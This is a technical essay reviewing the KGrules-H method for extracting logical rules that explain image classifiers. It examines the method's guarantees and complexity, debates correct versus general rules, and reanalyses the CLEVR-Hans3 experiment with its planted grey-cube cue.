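If we always merge by least common subsumer, the last query on the list, $L$, is the least common subsumer of all the most specific queries. Liartis and colleagues prove that no query with a recall of 1 has fewer exceptions than $L$.

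1. Every $a_i$ matches $r$, so $r$ is more general than the most specific query of each $a_i$.
2. $L$ is the most specific query with that property, so $r$ is also more general than $L$.
3. Every match of $L$ is therefore a match of $r$: $\text{cert}(L, S) \subseteq \text{cert}(r, S)$.

Both queries match the whole positive set, so they can differ only in their exceptions, and every exception of $L$ is also an exception of $r$. If some exact query $r$ exists, then

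$$P \subseteq \text{cert}(L, S) \subseteq \text{cert}(r, S) = P$$

and $L$ is exact too. When $L$ does have an exception, no query can cover the whole class without it.

The order of the merges doesn't affect this result, because the least common subsumer of a set of descriptions is the same however we group them. A poor dissimilarity score can therefore worsen the rules in the middle of the list, but not the last one.

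The last rule is the most general on the list, since every other rule was merged into it, directly or in steps. It is also the most specific rule that covers the whole class, so it includes everything the class has in common that a query can express. Less specific rules with a recall of 1, such as "a chair" and "an animal" in the example, never appear. In the experiment with computer-generated scenes, the rule for class 1 with a recall of 1 was "contains a large cube", so the images in that positive set had nothing else in common that a query could express.

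Because the rules are as specific as possible, they can include conditions that readers don't need. If the class consisted of images 4 and 5 alone, "a cat" and "a chair and a cat" would both be exact, and KGrules-H would return the longer one. The clean-up step can't remove the chair, because the condition is superfluous only for these five images, and a cat could appear without a chair in another set. On a table of mushroom records, the method's rules had 13 to 14 conditions on average, compared with one or two for RuleMatrix, an earlier method.

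The proof does not support Liartis and colleagues' broader guarantee that the method is sure to find a correct rule if one exists. Suppose the classifier had put only images 3 and 4 in the class. "A chair and a horse" and "a Siamese cat" would each be a correct rule matching one image. But KGrules-H would perform a single merge and return "a chair and an animal", which also matches image 5, so its list would contain no correct rule. The guarantee holds for rules that match exactly either the positive set or a group of images that the method merged on the way. A list of $n - 1$ rules can cover only a few of the $2^n - 1$ possible groups.

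### The cost of merging, and two ways to reduce it

The product of two queries with $m$ letters each has $m^2$ letters. Merging $n$ images can produce a query with $m^n$ letters and take time on the order of $m^{2n}$. A photograph's description has about 24 letters, one of them for the image itself. The product of three such descriptions can have 13,824 letters, and the product of five can have almost eight million.

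The clean-up step removes many of these letters, but it can leave some redundant ones. Consider the query "something next to a chair, and a cat next to a chair", with a separate letter for each chair. The first half is redundant, because the cat is already something next to a chair. To show this, we have to replace the letters for the "something" and its chair with those for the cat and its chair, both at once. The clean-up step compares only one letter with one other, so it finds nothing to delete. Removing every redundancy is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in all cases.

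Even a perfect clean-up would not always help. In *Extremal Fitting Problems for Conjunctive Queries*, ten Cate, Dalmau and colleagues (2022) study queries that return all of a set of positive examples and none of a set of negative ones. They prove that some collections of examples have fitting queries, but that all of these are exponentially large, so no method can avoid this growth. *Query Repairs* (2025), a paper on generalising or restricting queries that give wrong answers, shows that computing the most cautious generalisation takes only polynomial time if the number of examples has a fixed bound. The growth therefore comes more from the number of images we merge than from the detail of each description.

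KGrules-HT, a variant of the method, sets a limit $t$ on the number of letters. If a merged query exceeds the limit after the clean-up, the method discards it. Liartis and colleagues had already used this limit in their first version of the algorithm in 2021. For $n$ images the running time is now on the order of

$$n^3 + n^2t^2 + nt^4$$

which is polynomial. But the two queries that went into a rejected merge disappear as well, and their images take no further part. The last rule may then miss some of the class, and if $t$ is very low the list can be empty. Each rule that survives is still the least common subsumer of the images merged into it, so the guarantee holds for those images but no longer for the class.

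*Greedy matching* replaces the product with a simpler merge. It pairs each letter of the smaller query with at most one letter of the larger one and keeps the conditions that both queries share under that pairing, so the result never has more letters than the smaller query. Finding the best pairing is hard, so the method starts with the two images and repeatedly adds the connected pair that preserves the most conditions. For images 3 and 4, it pairs the two chairs and the two animals and produces "a chair and an animal", with no surplus letters to remove.

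In other cases greedy matching loses information. Suppose one image contains only a large cube, and another contains a large sphere and a small cube. The product pairs the large cube with both objects and gives "something large and a cube". Greedy matching can use the large cube only once, so it gives only "something large" or "a cube". If it keeps "a cube", the rule also matches an image with only a small cube, which the product would have excluded. The last rule can then have avoidable exceptions, and the method may miss an exact rule that exists. Liartis and colleagues accepted this loss for the photographs because the clean-up could not shrink the products enough. For the digits they used both greedy matching and the size limit.

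### Why the list runs from precise to general

KGrules-H first merges images with nearly identical descriptions, so its early queries lose few conditions and probably match few images outside the class. The final merges often join groups that share only a broad kind of object, such as "animal", which many images outside the class also contain.

Each merged query is more general than the two it replaces, but Liartis and colleagues describe the full list as only roughly decreasing in specificity, because it contains separate chains of merges that join only later. For example, two unusual images may stay unmerged until near the end and then merge with each other, which puts a rule with low recall just before the rule that covers everything. They score all the rules afterwards and leave the user to rank them.

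The approach assumes that images with similar descriptions have similar labels. If a classifier separates images by a single detail, such as the colour of one cube, that detail adds only one point to the dissimilarity score, so two images that share it may score as less similar than two that don't. The method may then drop the detail in an early merge, and later merges cannot restore it.

### Most specific, most general and smallest

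The last rule of KGrules-H was already known in database theory in another form. Ten Cate and colleagues restate an older theorem that if any query fits a set of examples, the product of the positive examples also fits, and they show that this product is the most specific query that fits. They also show that any query between two fitting queries in generality fits as well. The exact rules for a class therefore form a range, and KGrules-H returns the most specific one.

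The most general rules would often suit a reader better, since they contain only the conditions needed to exclude other images, but they are much harder to compute. There may be several such rules, none more general than another, or no finite set that represents them all. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that when a finite set does exist, its size can be doubly exponential in the size of the examples.

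A user who wants to predict the classifier's labels for new images may prefer a third kind of query, the smallest one that fits the examples. In *Extremal Fitting CQs do not Generalize*, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) study algorithms that are given examples drawn at random from some source and labelled by a hidden query, and that return a query fitting those examples. Such an algorithm generalises well if, with high probability, its query gives the same label as the hidden one on nearly all further examples from that source. The researchers prove that an algorithm that always returns the smallest fitting query can generalise well from a polynomial number of examples. In general, an algorithm that always returns the most specific fitting query cannot, and neither can one that returns a most general fitting query whenever one exists.

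The result for the most specific query is intuitive, because such a query keeps every condition that the positive examples share, including accidental ones. KGrules-H chooses the rule with the fewest exceptions among the available images, so it may get a worse rule for other images. But the theorem concerns worst cases and assumes that some query generated the labels, which may not be true when the labels come from a neural network. It therefore doesn't show how often the method's rules fail on real images. Finding the smallest query instead would not be easy, because the simplest way is to try all queries in order of size.

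DL-Learner's bias towards short descriptions is in line with the theorem, although DL-Learner uses a different language from the one the theorem covers. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (2025) gives similar negative results for ALC, the logic Sarker and colleagues used, for algorithms that return the most specific or the most general fitting description.

When no query matches the positive set exactly, we can approximate it with a query that returns every positive image and some others, or with one that returns only positive images but misses some. In *QDEF and Its Approximations in OBDM*, Cima, Croce and Lenzerini (2021) call the first kind complete, which preserves recall, and the second sound, which preserves precision. Among queries without "or", the last rule of KGrules-H is the best complete approximation, since it includes every positive image and the fewest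 others.

There may be no single best rule among those that are correct, meaning that they match only images in the class. If the class consists of images 3 and 4, "a chair and a horse" and "a Siamese cat" are both correct, but each covers only one of the two images. Neither is more general than the other, and no correct rule covers both images, because every rule that does also matches image 5, which is outside the class.

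Allowing "or" would join the two rules into one and make the computation much easier. Ten Cate and colleagues show that if we may connect queries with "or", we can construct a fitting one in polynomial time whenever one exists, by joining the most specific queries of all the positive images. But the result describes each image separately and doesn't generalise. Liartis and colleagues rejected two published algorithms for best complete and best sound solutions because their output amounted to one long "or" of the positive examples.

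## Four views on which rules a user should see

For a class of 100 images, KGrules-H can return 99 rules, far more than a user wants to read. Published work offers four views on what to show instead. The first three are to show only correct rules, to show general rules with their exceptions, and to show several rules that together cover the class. The fourth is an objection to the other three, that such rules only summarise a classifier's predictions and so shouldn't be called explanations. The Athens group has used or defended each of the three ways of showing rules, and it accepts part of the objection.

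### Only correct rules

Dervakos and colleagues looked only for correct rules. They reason that if a classifier is a black box, we know for certain only how it labelled the images in the explanation dataset. A correct rule stays within that knowledge because it only restates some of the observed labels in a shorter form. For example, someone who knows that "a cat" is a correct rule for "domestic animal" can work out the labels of images 4 and 5 from their descriptions alone.

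This doesn't work for a rule with exceptions. The precision of "a chair" doesn't show which of its four matches is the exception, so the reader has to look it up before applying the rule to any of them. Liartis and colleagues expected correct rules to be more informative than rules with the highest degree because a correct rule translates directly into an if-then statement, while a reader needs to see the exceptions to understand the other kind.

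Correct rules for different classes also can't contradict each other, because an image that matched two of them would need two labels, and the classifier gives each image only one. Rules with exceptions can contradict each other. In the five-image example, "a chair" is a rule for "domestic animal" and "a horse" is a rule for "another class", each with one exception. Image 3 contains both objects, so the two rules give it different labels.

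One objection to correct rules is that they cover too few images. Dervakos and colleagues responded by showing the correct rule with the highest recall for each class, but this doesn't help when even that rule has low recall. A correct rule is also guaranteed to hold only on the explanation dataset, so how well it helps a user understand the classifier depends on whether it holds for other images.

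### General rules with their exceptions

By 2023 the group regarded the restriction to correct rules as a possible drawback. Suppose a classifier puts 100 photographs that contain a bicycle in the class "street", and one more in the class "shop". The rule "a bicycle" has a precision of 0.99 for "street", but the shop photograph makes it incorrect. To make it correct, we have to add a condition that the shop photograph doesn't meet, such as "a tree", and the rule then no longer covers street photographs without a tree. The user gets a longer rule about fewer images, and doesn't learn that almost every photograph with a bicycle gets the label "street".

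Liartis and colleagues argue that general rules can be easier to understand because they need fewer conditions. They also think the exceptions can help a user detect biases and study how the classifier treats outliers. The user can compare an exception with the other matches to see how it differs. If the bicycle in the shop is the only one next to a price tag, the price tag may have changed the label. Liartis and colleagues examined exceptions this way in their experiment with CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes.

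Listing the exceptions also restores the guarantee, since the rule is correct for all the other images. But Liartis and colleagues admit that examining the exceptions could be a lot of work, and they hope to develop a systematic way of using them.

Two kinds of rule count as general here, and the arguments for them are different. A rule with a recall of 1 states a necessary condition, which we can use to exclude images. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) defines such conditions for all possible inputs, not just those in a dataset. With $M$ for the classifier, a condition $\varphi$ is a global necessary reason for the class $c$ if

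$$\forall x:\ M(x) = c \ \rightarrow\ x \models \varphi$$

In words, every input that the classifier puts in $c$ satisfies $\varphi$. A condition that every input satisfies, whatever its class, also meets the definition but excludes nothing. The 2025 paper therefore looks for minimal necessary reasons, which it treats as the most informative.

When a rule states a necessary condition for a class, its exceptions are unsurprising. Even if every image in the class "car park" contains a wheel, we have no reason to think that every image with a wheel shows a car park. An image of a tractor in a field, for example, is an ordinary exception. There may also be many exceptions. For a class of 100 images, a rule with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1 has 900 exceptions.

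A rule with a high degree must have few exceptions and few misses. Let $n$ be the number of images in the class, $k$ the number of those that the rule matches, and $e$ the number of exceptions. The degree is $d = k/(n + e)$. Since $k$ can't be larger than $n$, and $e$ can't be negative,

$$e \le n\left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad n - k \le n(1 - d)$$

For a class of 100 images and a degree of 0.85, the rule has at most 17 exceptions and at most 15 misses. A person can look through 17 images, and each is worth checking because the rule comes close to describing the class. But unless its precision or recall is 1, the rule gives neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition.

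The argument that we can learn from exceptions therefore supports rules with a high degree. It gives little support to a rule with perfect recall and hundreds of exceptions, which is useful mainly for excluding images.

### Sets of rules

A single rule joins its conditions with "and", so it can't describe a class that contains two unrelated patterns. Suppose a classifier labels an image "kitchen" if it shows a stove, or if it shows a fridge and a table. Any single rule that covers the whole class can state only what the two groups share, perhaps "an appliance", but two rules can describe the class exactly. Liartis and colleagues give this as a reason for showing sets of rules, since several correct rules can together cover a positive set that no single correct rule captures.

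Methods for tabular data already returned several rules. RuleMatrix, which Ming, Qu and Bertini published in 2019, produces a rule list, in which each rule applies only to items that no earlier rule has matched. Skope-rules, an open-source program, also returns several rules. A rule in a list can be short because earlier rules have handled the awkward cases, but the user needs those earlier rules to interpret it. In an unordered set, the user can read each rule on its own.

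In its comparison with these methods, the Athens group built its sets from correct rules only. It started with the rule that had the most matches, then repeatedly added the rule that matched the most images not yet covered. This is quick, but it can choose more rules than necessary. Suppose a class has six images and three correct rules:

- Rule A matches images 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Rule B matches images 1, 2 and 5.
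- Rule C matches images 3, 4 and 6.

The procedure picks A and then has to add both B and C to cover the class, although B and C cover it without A. Liartis and colleagues don't claim their strategy is the best, and they note that it never considers rules with exceptions.

Joining the rules of a set with "or" gives a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, an "or" of several "ands". Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) use such formulas for image classifiers in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*. Vasu and Tadepalli (2024) had earlier proposed, in *Global Explanations for Image Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, that sets of relevant objects can explain how deep networks classify complex scenes. The 2026 method produces the object combinations that Vasu and Mangannavar store in their database, and joins those for each class into one formula. A formula for "bedroom" might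 begin "a bed and a wall, or a bed and a lamp, or ...".

Each "and" looks like an Athens rule, but it comes from an image in which those objects were enough for the classifier, whereas an Athens rule comes from comparing the descriptions of many images. The method therefore provides some evidence that the classifier responded to the objects, at least in that image. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli also give a legal argument for providing both local and global explanations, which they relate to the right to explanation in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They argue that individuals need transparency and organisations need to be accountable, and that the owner can meet both demands without giving up a proprietary model.

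*CFIRE* (2025) applies the same idea to numerical data. It combines local explanations into one "or" of "ands" for each class, whose conditions each require a value to lie within an interval.

A rule set that covers a whole class can become very long, because each unusual image may need its own rule. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) suggests building the formula for a class from only the most frequent explanations of single examples. Rare explanations may come from outliers, and including them risks what the paper calls "explanation overfitting". Liartis and colleagues, however, want the user to look at outliers. A user can probably do without the rare cases when seeking an overview of a classifier, but they may help when looking for its faults. Vasu and Mangannavar avoid the choice by letting users query the full collection.

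### Summaries of predictions

The phrase "summary of predictions" comes from the critic Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building a second model to explain a black box.

One of her objections is that an explanation of a true black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed with the black box on every input, we could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. This objection applies only partly to correct rules, which are right about every image they match in the explanation dataset and predict nothing about images they don't match.

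Her other objection is that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions almost perfectly and still be based on features the model doesn't use. For example, most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Rudin reports that both factors are correlated with race in all her datasets, so the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match such a model's predictions fairly accurately.

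Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the program's predictions, then claimed that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin argues that ProPublica's model could not establish this, though she doesn't claim to know that COMPAS is independent of race. She would call such results "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends".

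Her objection applies to image rules however we select them. As with the sore throats and the short recordings, if giraffes and dry grass appear in exactly the same photographs, the rules "a giraffe" and "dry grass" get the same scores, so even an exact rule can name the wrong one. Rudin warns that adding an explanation to a black box leaves two models to troubleshoot instead of one. A surprising exception to a rule may therefore come from a fault in the classifier, a poor rule or a wrong description.

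Liartis and colleagues reply that good scores make some link between a rule's terms and the classifier's workings plausible, even without a formal guarantee. If a rule is short and has high precision and recall, and if the explanation dataset takes possible biases into account, they consider it reasonable to assume at least some correlation between the rule's terms and those the classifier uses. (The paper has "low recall" at this point, probably by mistake.)

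Correlation alone doesn't answer Rudin, because race is also correlated with the factors the arrest model uses. The reply depends mostly on the condition about the dataset. If we add images of giraffes on tarmac and of dry grass without giraffes, the two rules no longer match the same images, and we can use their scores to tell which fits the classifier better. Liartis and colleagues compare a good explanation dataset to an exam that experts have carefully prepared for the black box, but the experts can only separate the attributes they think of.

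Adding detail to the descriptions doesn't remove the problem, and it also makes some query more likely to fit the class by coincidence, as the group acknowledges. The group would like to measure how likely this is for a given rule, but considers such a measure hard to compute. In its experiments, it instead tested some rules on held-out data and compared others with heat maps.

Other researchers have tried to build the link into the method. *GIFT* starts from counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's output, and uses vision–language models to describe the alterations. In *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turn neurons in a network's last layer into rule conditions and use causal validation to connect them to visual concepts. Unlike the Athens method, their method requires access to the inside of the network.

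Rudin's own remedy is to replace the black box with an interpretable model. The difference between a replacement and an explanation can be small. RuleMatrix explains black boxes with a kind of rule list from a 2017 paper that Rudin co-wrote, while Rudin offers a three-rule model as an equally accurate alternative to COMPAS. Images are harder, but Rudin believes that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli object that fully interpretable models often require laborious feature engineering in computer vision and still achieve only modest accuracy.

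### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

Liartis and colleagues don't settle on one way of choosing rules, because users may care about different scores. For the computer-generated scenes and the photographs, they show the best rule by precision, by recall and by degree. For the mushroom records, they show only sets of correct rules.

Their opinions also vary. They expected correct rules to be more informative for the handwritten digits. But in their closing discussion they judged, with one class of CLEVR-Hans3 in mind, that a user would probably learn more from a general rule and its few exceptions than from the best correct rule or a set of correct rules. They leave how to choose rules that are both informative and understandable to future work.

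Part of the disagreement is about what users need, and no experiment will settle that. The rest depends on four questions that evidence can answer:

- Does a general rule with a few exceptions reveal more about a classifier than a correct rule does? This depends on how much of the class a correct rule leaves out, and on whether the exceptions have something in common that points to a bias.
- Do the rules hold for images outside the explanation dataset? If correct rules fail on new images as often as general ones do, their guarantee is a weak reason to prefer them. The same test can show whether a large set of rules has merely memorised unusual images.
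- Does the classifier respond to the attributes that a rule names? If we change an attribute and the label stays the same, high scores can't save the rule from Rudin's objection.
- Can people use the rules and their exceptions? A short rule may still mislead a reader who ignores its exceptions, and a set of correct rules may be too long for anyone to apply.

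## Whether a general rule with exceptions tells more than a correct one

It is easier to tell which kind of rule reveals more about a classifier when the classifier's faults are already known. In their experiment with CLEVR-Hans3, Liartis and colleagues trained a network on images with deliberate false cues, extracted rules from its labels, and looked at which rules revealed the cues.

### A classifier trained on false cues

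Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, introduced the dataset and named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Each image is a computer-generated scene with three to ten objects. An object is a cube, a cylinder or a sphere, either large or small, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. A pair of objects defines each class:

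| Class | Definition | False cue in training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the cube has a random colour |
| 2 | a small metal cube and a small sphere | the small sphere is always metal | the sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none | no change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. Stammer and colleagues generated them so that no image contains the full combination for another class. For example, a large cube can appear in a class 3 image, but not with a large cylinder. This guarantee lets us calculate several figures below that the Athens group did not publish.

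A network can get every class 1 training image right by learning the definition of the class or by learning to look for a grey cube. Its accuracy on the test images can show which it learned, but its accuracy on the validation images can't, because they contain the same cue as the training images.

Liartis and colleagues used a ResNet34, an image network designed in 2015, and followed the training procedure of the dataset's creators. It scored 99.4% on the validation images but only 71% on the test images. Five networks that Stammer and colleagues trained from different random starting points averaged 99.55% and 70.34%, with little variation, so the drop was not an accident of one training run. Newer systems still have trouble with the dataset. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports four accuracies on CLEVR-Hans3 with the cues, and two of them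 fall by 26 and 32 percentage points without the cues.

The experiment therefore uses an older, fairly small network with a bias that the researchers expected to find. This makes the rules easy to judge, but finding an unsuspected bias in a current model would be harder.

The 2,250 test images served as the explanation dataset. This is how the classifier labelled them:

| | Put in class 1 | Put in class 2 | Put in class 3 |
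|---|---|---|---|
| Really class 1 | 118 | 511 | 121 |
| Really class 2 | 5 | 736 | 9 |
| Really class 3 | 2 | 0 | 748 |
| Size of the positive set | 125 | 1,247 | 878 |
| Base rate | 0.056 | 0.554 | 0.390 |

The classifier labelled only 118 of the 750 class 1 images correctly. It had no "none of these" option, so, as Liartis and colleagues point out, it had to assign the rest to other classes. Most went to class 2, where they make up 41% of the positive set. A good description of the images assigned to class 2 therefore has to account for two quite different kinds of image.

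### The best rules for each class

The group ran KGrules-H on each positive set and merged descriptions by taking their least common subsumer. The table shows the best rule by each score. Where several rules were correct, it shows the one with the highest recall. Semicolons separate the conditions, and one object may satisfy more than one of them.

| Class | Best by | Conditions | Precision | Recall | Degree | Matches in the positive set |
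|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | precision, degree | large grey cube; large cylinder; large metal object | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 83 |
| 1 | recall | large cube | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 125 |
| 2 | precision | small sphere; large rubber object; small metal cube; small brown object; small rubber cylinder | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 116 |
| 2 | recall | cube | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1,247 |
| 2 | degree | metal cube; small metal object | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1,005 |
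| 3 | precision | metal blue object; large blue sphere; small yellow sphere; small rubber object; metal sphere | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 365 |
| 3 | recall | large object; sphere | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 878 |
| 3 | degree | small yellow sphere; large blue sphere | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 748 |

The correct rules cover between 9% and 66% of their classes. All three contain the full definition of the class plus some additions, and most of the disagreement is about how valuable those additions are.

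### Class 1 and the grey cube

The correct rule for class 1 adds to the definition that the cube has to be grey and that the image has to contain a large metal object. Anyone who knows the definition can immediately spot both additions, and grey is the planted cue. As Stammer and colleagues point out, a heat map would be less helpful, because it could highlight the cube without showing that its colour mattered.

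The rule alone doesn't show which of the two additions matters, so Liartis and colleagues removed each of them by hand and counted again:

- Without the large metal object, the rule has 93 matches and no exceptions. Its recall rises from 0.66 to 93/125, or 0.74.
- Without grey, it has 108 matches in the positive set and 547 exceptions. Its precision falls from 1 to 0.16.

Removing the metal object adds ten images, all in the positive set, while removing grey adds 572, of which only 25 are in the positive set.

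The search therefore missed a correct rule that was shorter and more general than the one it returned. KGrules-H only lists rules for the groups of images it forms by merging, and it evidently never formed a group whose common description was "a large grey cube and a large cylinder". The paper describes the shorter rule as returning "almost the entire class", which is an overstatement because the rule misses a quarter of the class.

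Still, the 93 matches explain most of the classifier's errors on class 1. With eight colours assigned at random, we would expect about 94 of the 750 class 1 test images to have a grey cube. No image from another class contains both a large grey cube and a large cylinder, so the 93 matches are exactly the class 1 images with a large grey cube. The classifier got all 93 right, but only 25 of the other 657 class 1 images, or less than 4%.

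The metal object may have some effect on the classifier, even though removing the condition does not lower precision. All 25 of those images contain a large metal object, while 85 of the 657 do not. If metal made no difference, there would be roughly a 3% chance that none of the 25 came from those 85. This is weak evidence, especially since it comes from looking through the figures afterwards.

Knowing about the grey cube is also useful in practice. Stammer and colleagues used a second type of network, which converts the image into a list of objects and then classifies the list. When they penalised this network during training for relying on grey, its accuracy on class 1 rose from 53% to 84%. A user can only make that kind of correction after finding out which attribute is at fault.

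The obvious candidate for a more general rule is the class definition, "a large cube and a large cylinder". It matches all 750 class 1 images, but only 118 of them are in the positive set, so it has a precision of 0.16 and 632 exceptions. Generality means something different in work on training. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) uses CLEVR-Hans to test whether a system learns the most general rule for a class or a narrower one that happens to fit the training data. The general rule is the right answer in that test, but not when we explain a classifier that has already learned the narrower rule, because the explanation should then give the rule it learned.

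### Class 3 and its two exceptions

For class 3, the rule with the best degree is "a small yellow sphere and a large blue sphere". It matches 750 images, 748 of which the classifier put in class 3. The correct rule adds three conditions to these two, which exclude the two exceptions but also 383 images that the classifier put in class 3.

They are also misleading. Class 3 has no planted cue, and the classifier gives the expected label to 99.7% of the images with the two spheres, whatever else they contain. But a user who found the grey cube by looking for additions to a definition would suspect that the classifier relies on a metal sphere or a small rubber object. The rule also looks more complicated than it is, because a large blue metal sphere and a small yellow rubber sphere can together satisfy all five conditions.

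Liartis and colleagues then found that the two exceptions, which the classifier had put in class 1, both contain a large grey cube. The exceptions to a rule about class 3 therefore revealed the false cue from class 1. The correct rule for class 3 could not have done this because it has no exceptions.

A rough calculation supports the group's reading, although there are only two images. If the other objects in the scenes have random attributes, about one in 48 is a large grey cube, and fewer than one in ten class 3 images should contain one. The chance that both exceptions contain one by coincidence is then below 1%.

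By the same calculation, dozens of other class 3 images probably contain a large grey cube too, and the classifier still put them in class 3. The group did not check this. An attribute that all the exceptions share is informative only if we also know how common it is among the other matches. The comparison would probably show that a large grey cube sometimes changes the label but usually doesn't. That counts against one of the group's broader conclusions, that the classifier tended to ignore the combined presence of several objects. If a large grey cube were enough for class 1, the classifier should have put dozens of images from classes 2 and 3 there, but it put only seven.

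The general rule for class 3 has a more serious limit. It restates the dataset creators' intended definition, and it matches exactly the 750 images that belong to the class. Its 130 misses are therefore the 121 class 1 images and nine class 2 images that the classifier wrongly put in class 3. These make up about 15% of the images the classifier puts there, but neither the rule nor its two exceptions describe them. A user who reads only the rule and its exceptions would therefore conclude that the classifier has learned class 3 almost perfectly.

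The correct rule is no better in this respect, since its 513 misses include the same 130. Showing the misses as well as the exceptions would fix this, but the group did not do so. It proposes to explain narrower sets in future, such as the images that the classifier wrongly puts in a class. Here, that would mean searching for a rule that describes the 130 misses alone. The search would need the true labels, which are available for a test set like this one.

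### Class 2 and the rejected images

Neither kind of rule does well on class 2. The correct rule covers 9% of the positive set, and it is not a sensible account of the class because it adds elements such as a small brown object and a small rubber cylinder to the definition.

The definition alone, "a small metal cube and a small sphere", would have been a much better rule. It matches the 750 images that really belong to class 2, and 736 of them are in the positive set, so its precision is 0.98 and its recall is 0.59. The correct rule's three additions remove 14 exceptions but also 620 correct matches, or about 44 for each exception. That is a poor trade-off, though not as poor as in class 3, where about 190 correct matches were lost for each exception removed.

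The published rule with the best degree is "a metal cube and a small metal object". One small metal cube satisfies both conditions, so the rule matches every real class 2 image. These images make up 736 of its 1,005 matches in the positive set. The other 269 are class 1 images that happen to contain objects satisfying the rule. The rule also has about 280 exceptions. Its 242 misses are all class 1 images that the classifier wrongly put in class 2.

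None of the rules for class 2 includes a metal sphere, the false cue planted in that class. This fits the classifier's behaviour, since it recognised 98% of the class 2 images even though their spheres no longer had to be metal. Stammer and colleagues also found that their networks had much more difficulty with grey than with metal. The rules for class 2 at least did not wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on the planted cue.

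But they say nothing useful about the 511 class 1 images. What most of these have in common is a large cube that is *not* grey, and the Athens queries can't express that. A set of rules could list the other seven colours one by one. A simpler solution is to accept exceptions and use two general rules for class 2:

- "a small metal cube and a small sphere", with 736 correct matches and 14 exceptions
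- "a large cube and a large cylinder", with 511 correct matches and 239 exceptions

No image satisfies both rules, so together they match 1,500 images. These include the whole positive set of 1,247, which gives the pair a recall of 1 and a precision and degree of 0.83. The best published single rule has a degree of 0.65. The pair is also far more informative. "A large cube and a large cylinder" is the definition of class 1, so a user would learn that the classifier puts most images that fit this definition in class 2. Of the 239 exceptions, 93 have a large grey cube, so looking through them would lead the user to the planted cue.

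This pair is easy to write down when we already have the class definitions and the table of errors, and KGrules-H might not have found it. But the example shows that a set of rules with exceptions can beat both a single general rule and a set of correct rules. The group's experiments left out only this combination.

### Rules that cover the whole class

The weakest rules in the experiment are those with a recall of 1. A rule that matches the whole positive set can't have a precision below the base rate, because the worst it can do is match every other image too. The three rules are not far above that minimum:

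| Class | Rule | Precision | Base rate | Precision divided by base rate | Images the rule excludes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube | 0.09 | 0.056 | 1.6 | 860 of the 2,125 outside the class |
| 2 | cube | 0.63 | 0.554 | 1.1 | 270 of the 1,003 outside the class |
| 3 | large object; sphere | 0.42 | 0.390 | 1.1 | 160 of the 1,372 outside the class |

The counts in the last column are approximate because the group published the precision to only two decimal places.

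The search did not cause these low figures. If merging runs to the end without a size limit, the last rule KGrules-H returns has the fewest exceptions of any query that covers the whole class. All queries with a recall of 1 have the same correct matches, so the one with the fewest exceptions also has the highest precision. Therefore, no list of conditions joined by "and" could cover all of class 1 with higher precision than "a large cube" does.

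It is unclear whether the group used a size limit. In 2021, Liartis and colleagues attributed the same results to the version of the algorithm that has one, while the later paper names the version without it. The argument holds either way, because a rule that survives the size limit is still the most specific query for the images merged into it. Any query that covers the class must also match those images, so it must match everything the surviving rule matches, including its exceptions.

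The rule "no large cube, not class 1" lets a user rule out class 1 for about 40% of the images that the classifier put in other classes, which is more than the corresponding rules do for the other two classes. It also shows that the classifier kept to one half of the definition even when it was wrong, because all seven images that it wrongly put in class 1 contain a large cube. Both points describe a pattern across 2,250 images. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) makes a stronger kind of claim by dividing a single image into the parts that are sufficient and the parts that are necessary for its label.

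The rule can't mention grey, because 25 images in the positive set have a large cube of another colour. A user who saw only this rule would therefore miss the bias.

The rule contains the large cube from the definition but not the large cylinder, and Liartis and colleagues take this to show that the classifier learned to pay more attention to cubes than to cylinders. The evidence for that is thin, since the cylinder is missing because of only seven of the 125 images in the positive set. The other 118 are real class 1 images, which contain a large cylinder by definition. The seven contain a large cube, so they can't also contain a large cylinder, or they would belong to class 1.

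This is a general weakness of requiring perfect recall, since a single unusual image can remove a condition that all the others satisfy. If we accept a recall of 0.94, we can put the cylinder condition back in the rule, and precision rises from 0.09 to 0.16. That is still low, but the rule now has about half as many exceptions.

### Which version of the claim survives

Liartis and colleagues judged a general rule with a few exceptions more informative than correct rules, and they had class 3 in mind. The figures support them when single rules are compared. Their own test of removing conditions can show how far the claim extends to other classes, and it is applied below to all the additions that the correct rules made to the class definitions. The figures for class 1 come from their experiment, and those for the other classes follow from the scores and the table of errors.

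| Class | Conditions removed from the correct rule | Matches this adds | Share of them in the positive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large metal object | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | grey | 572 | 4% |
| 2 | large rubber object; small brown object; small rubber cylinder | 634 | 98% |
| 3 | metal blue object; small rubber object; metal sphere | 385 | 99% |

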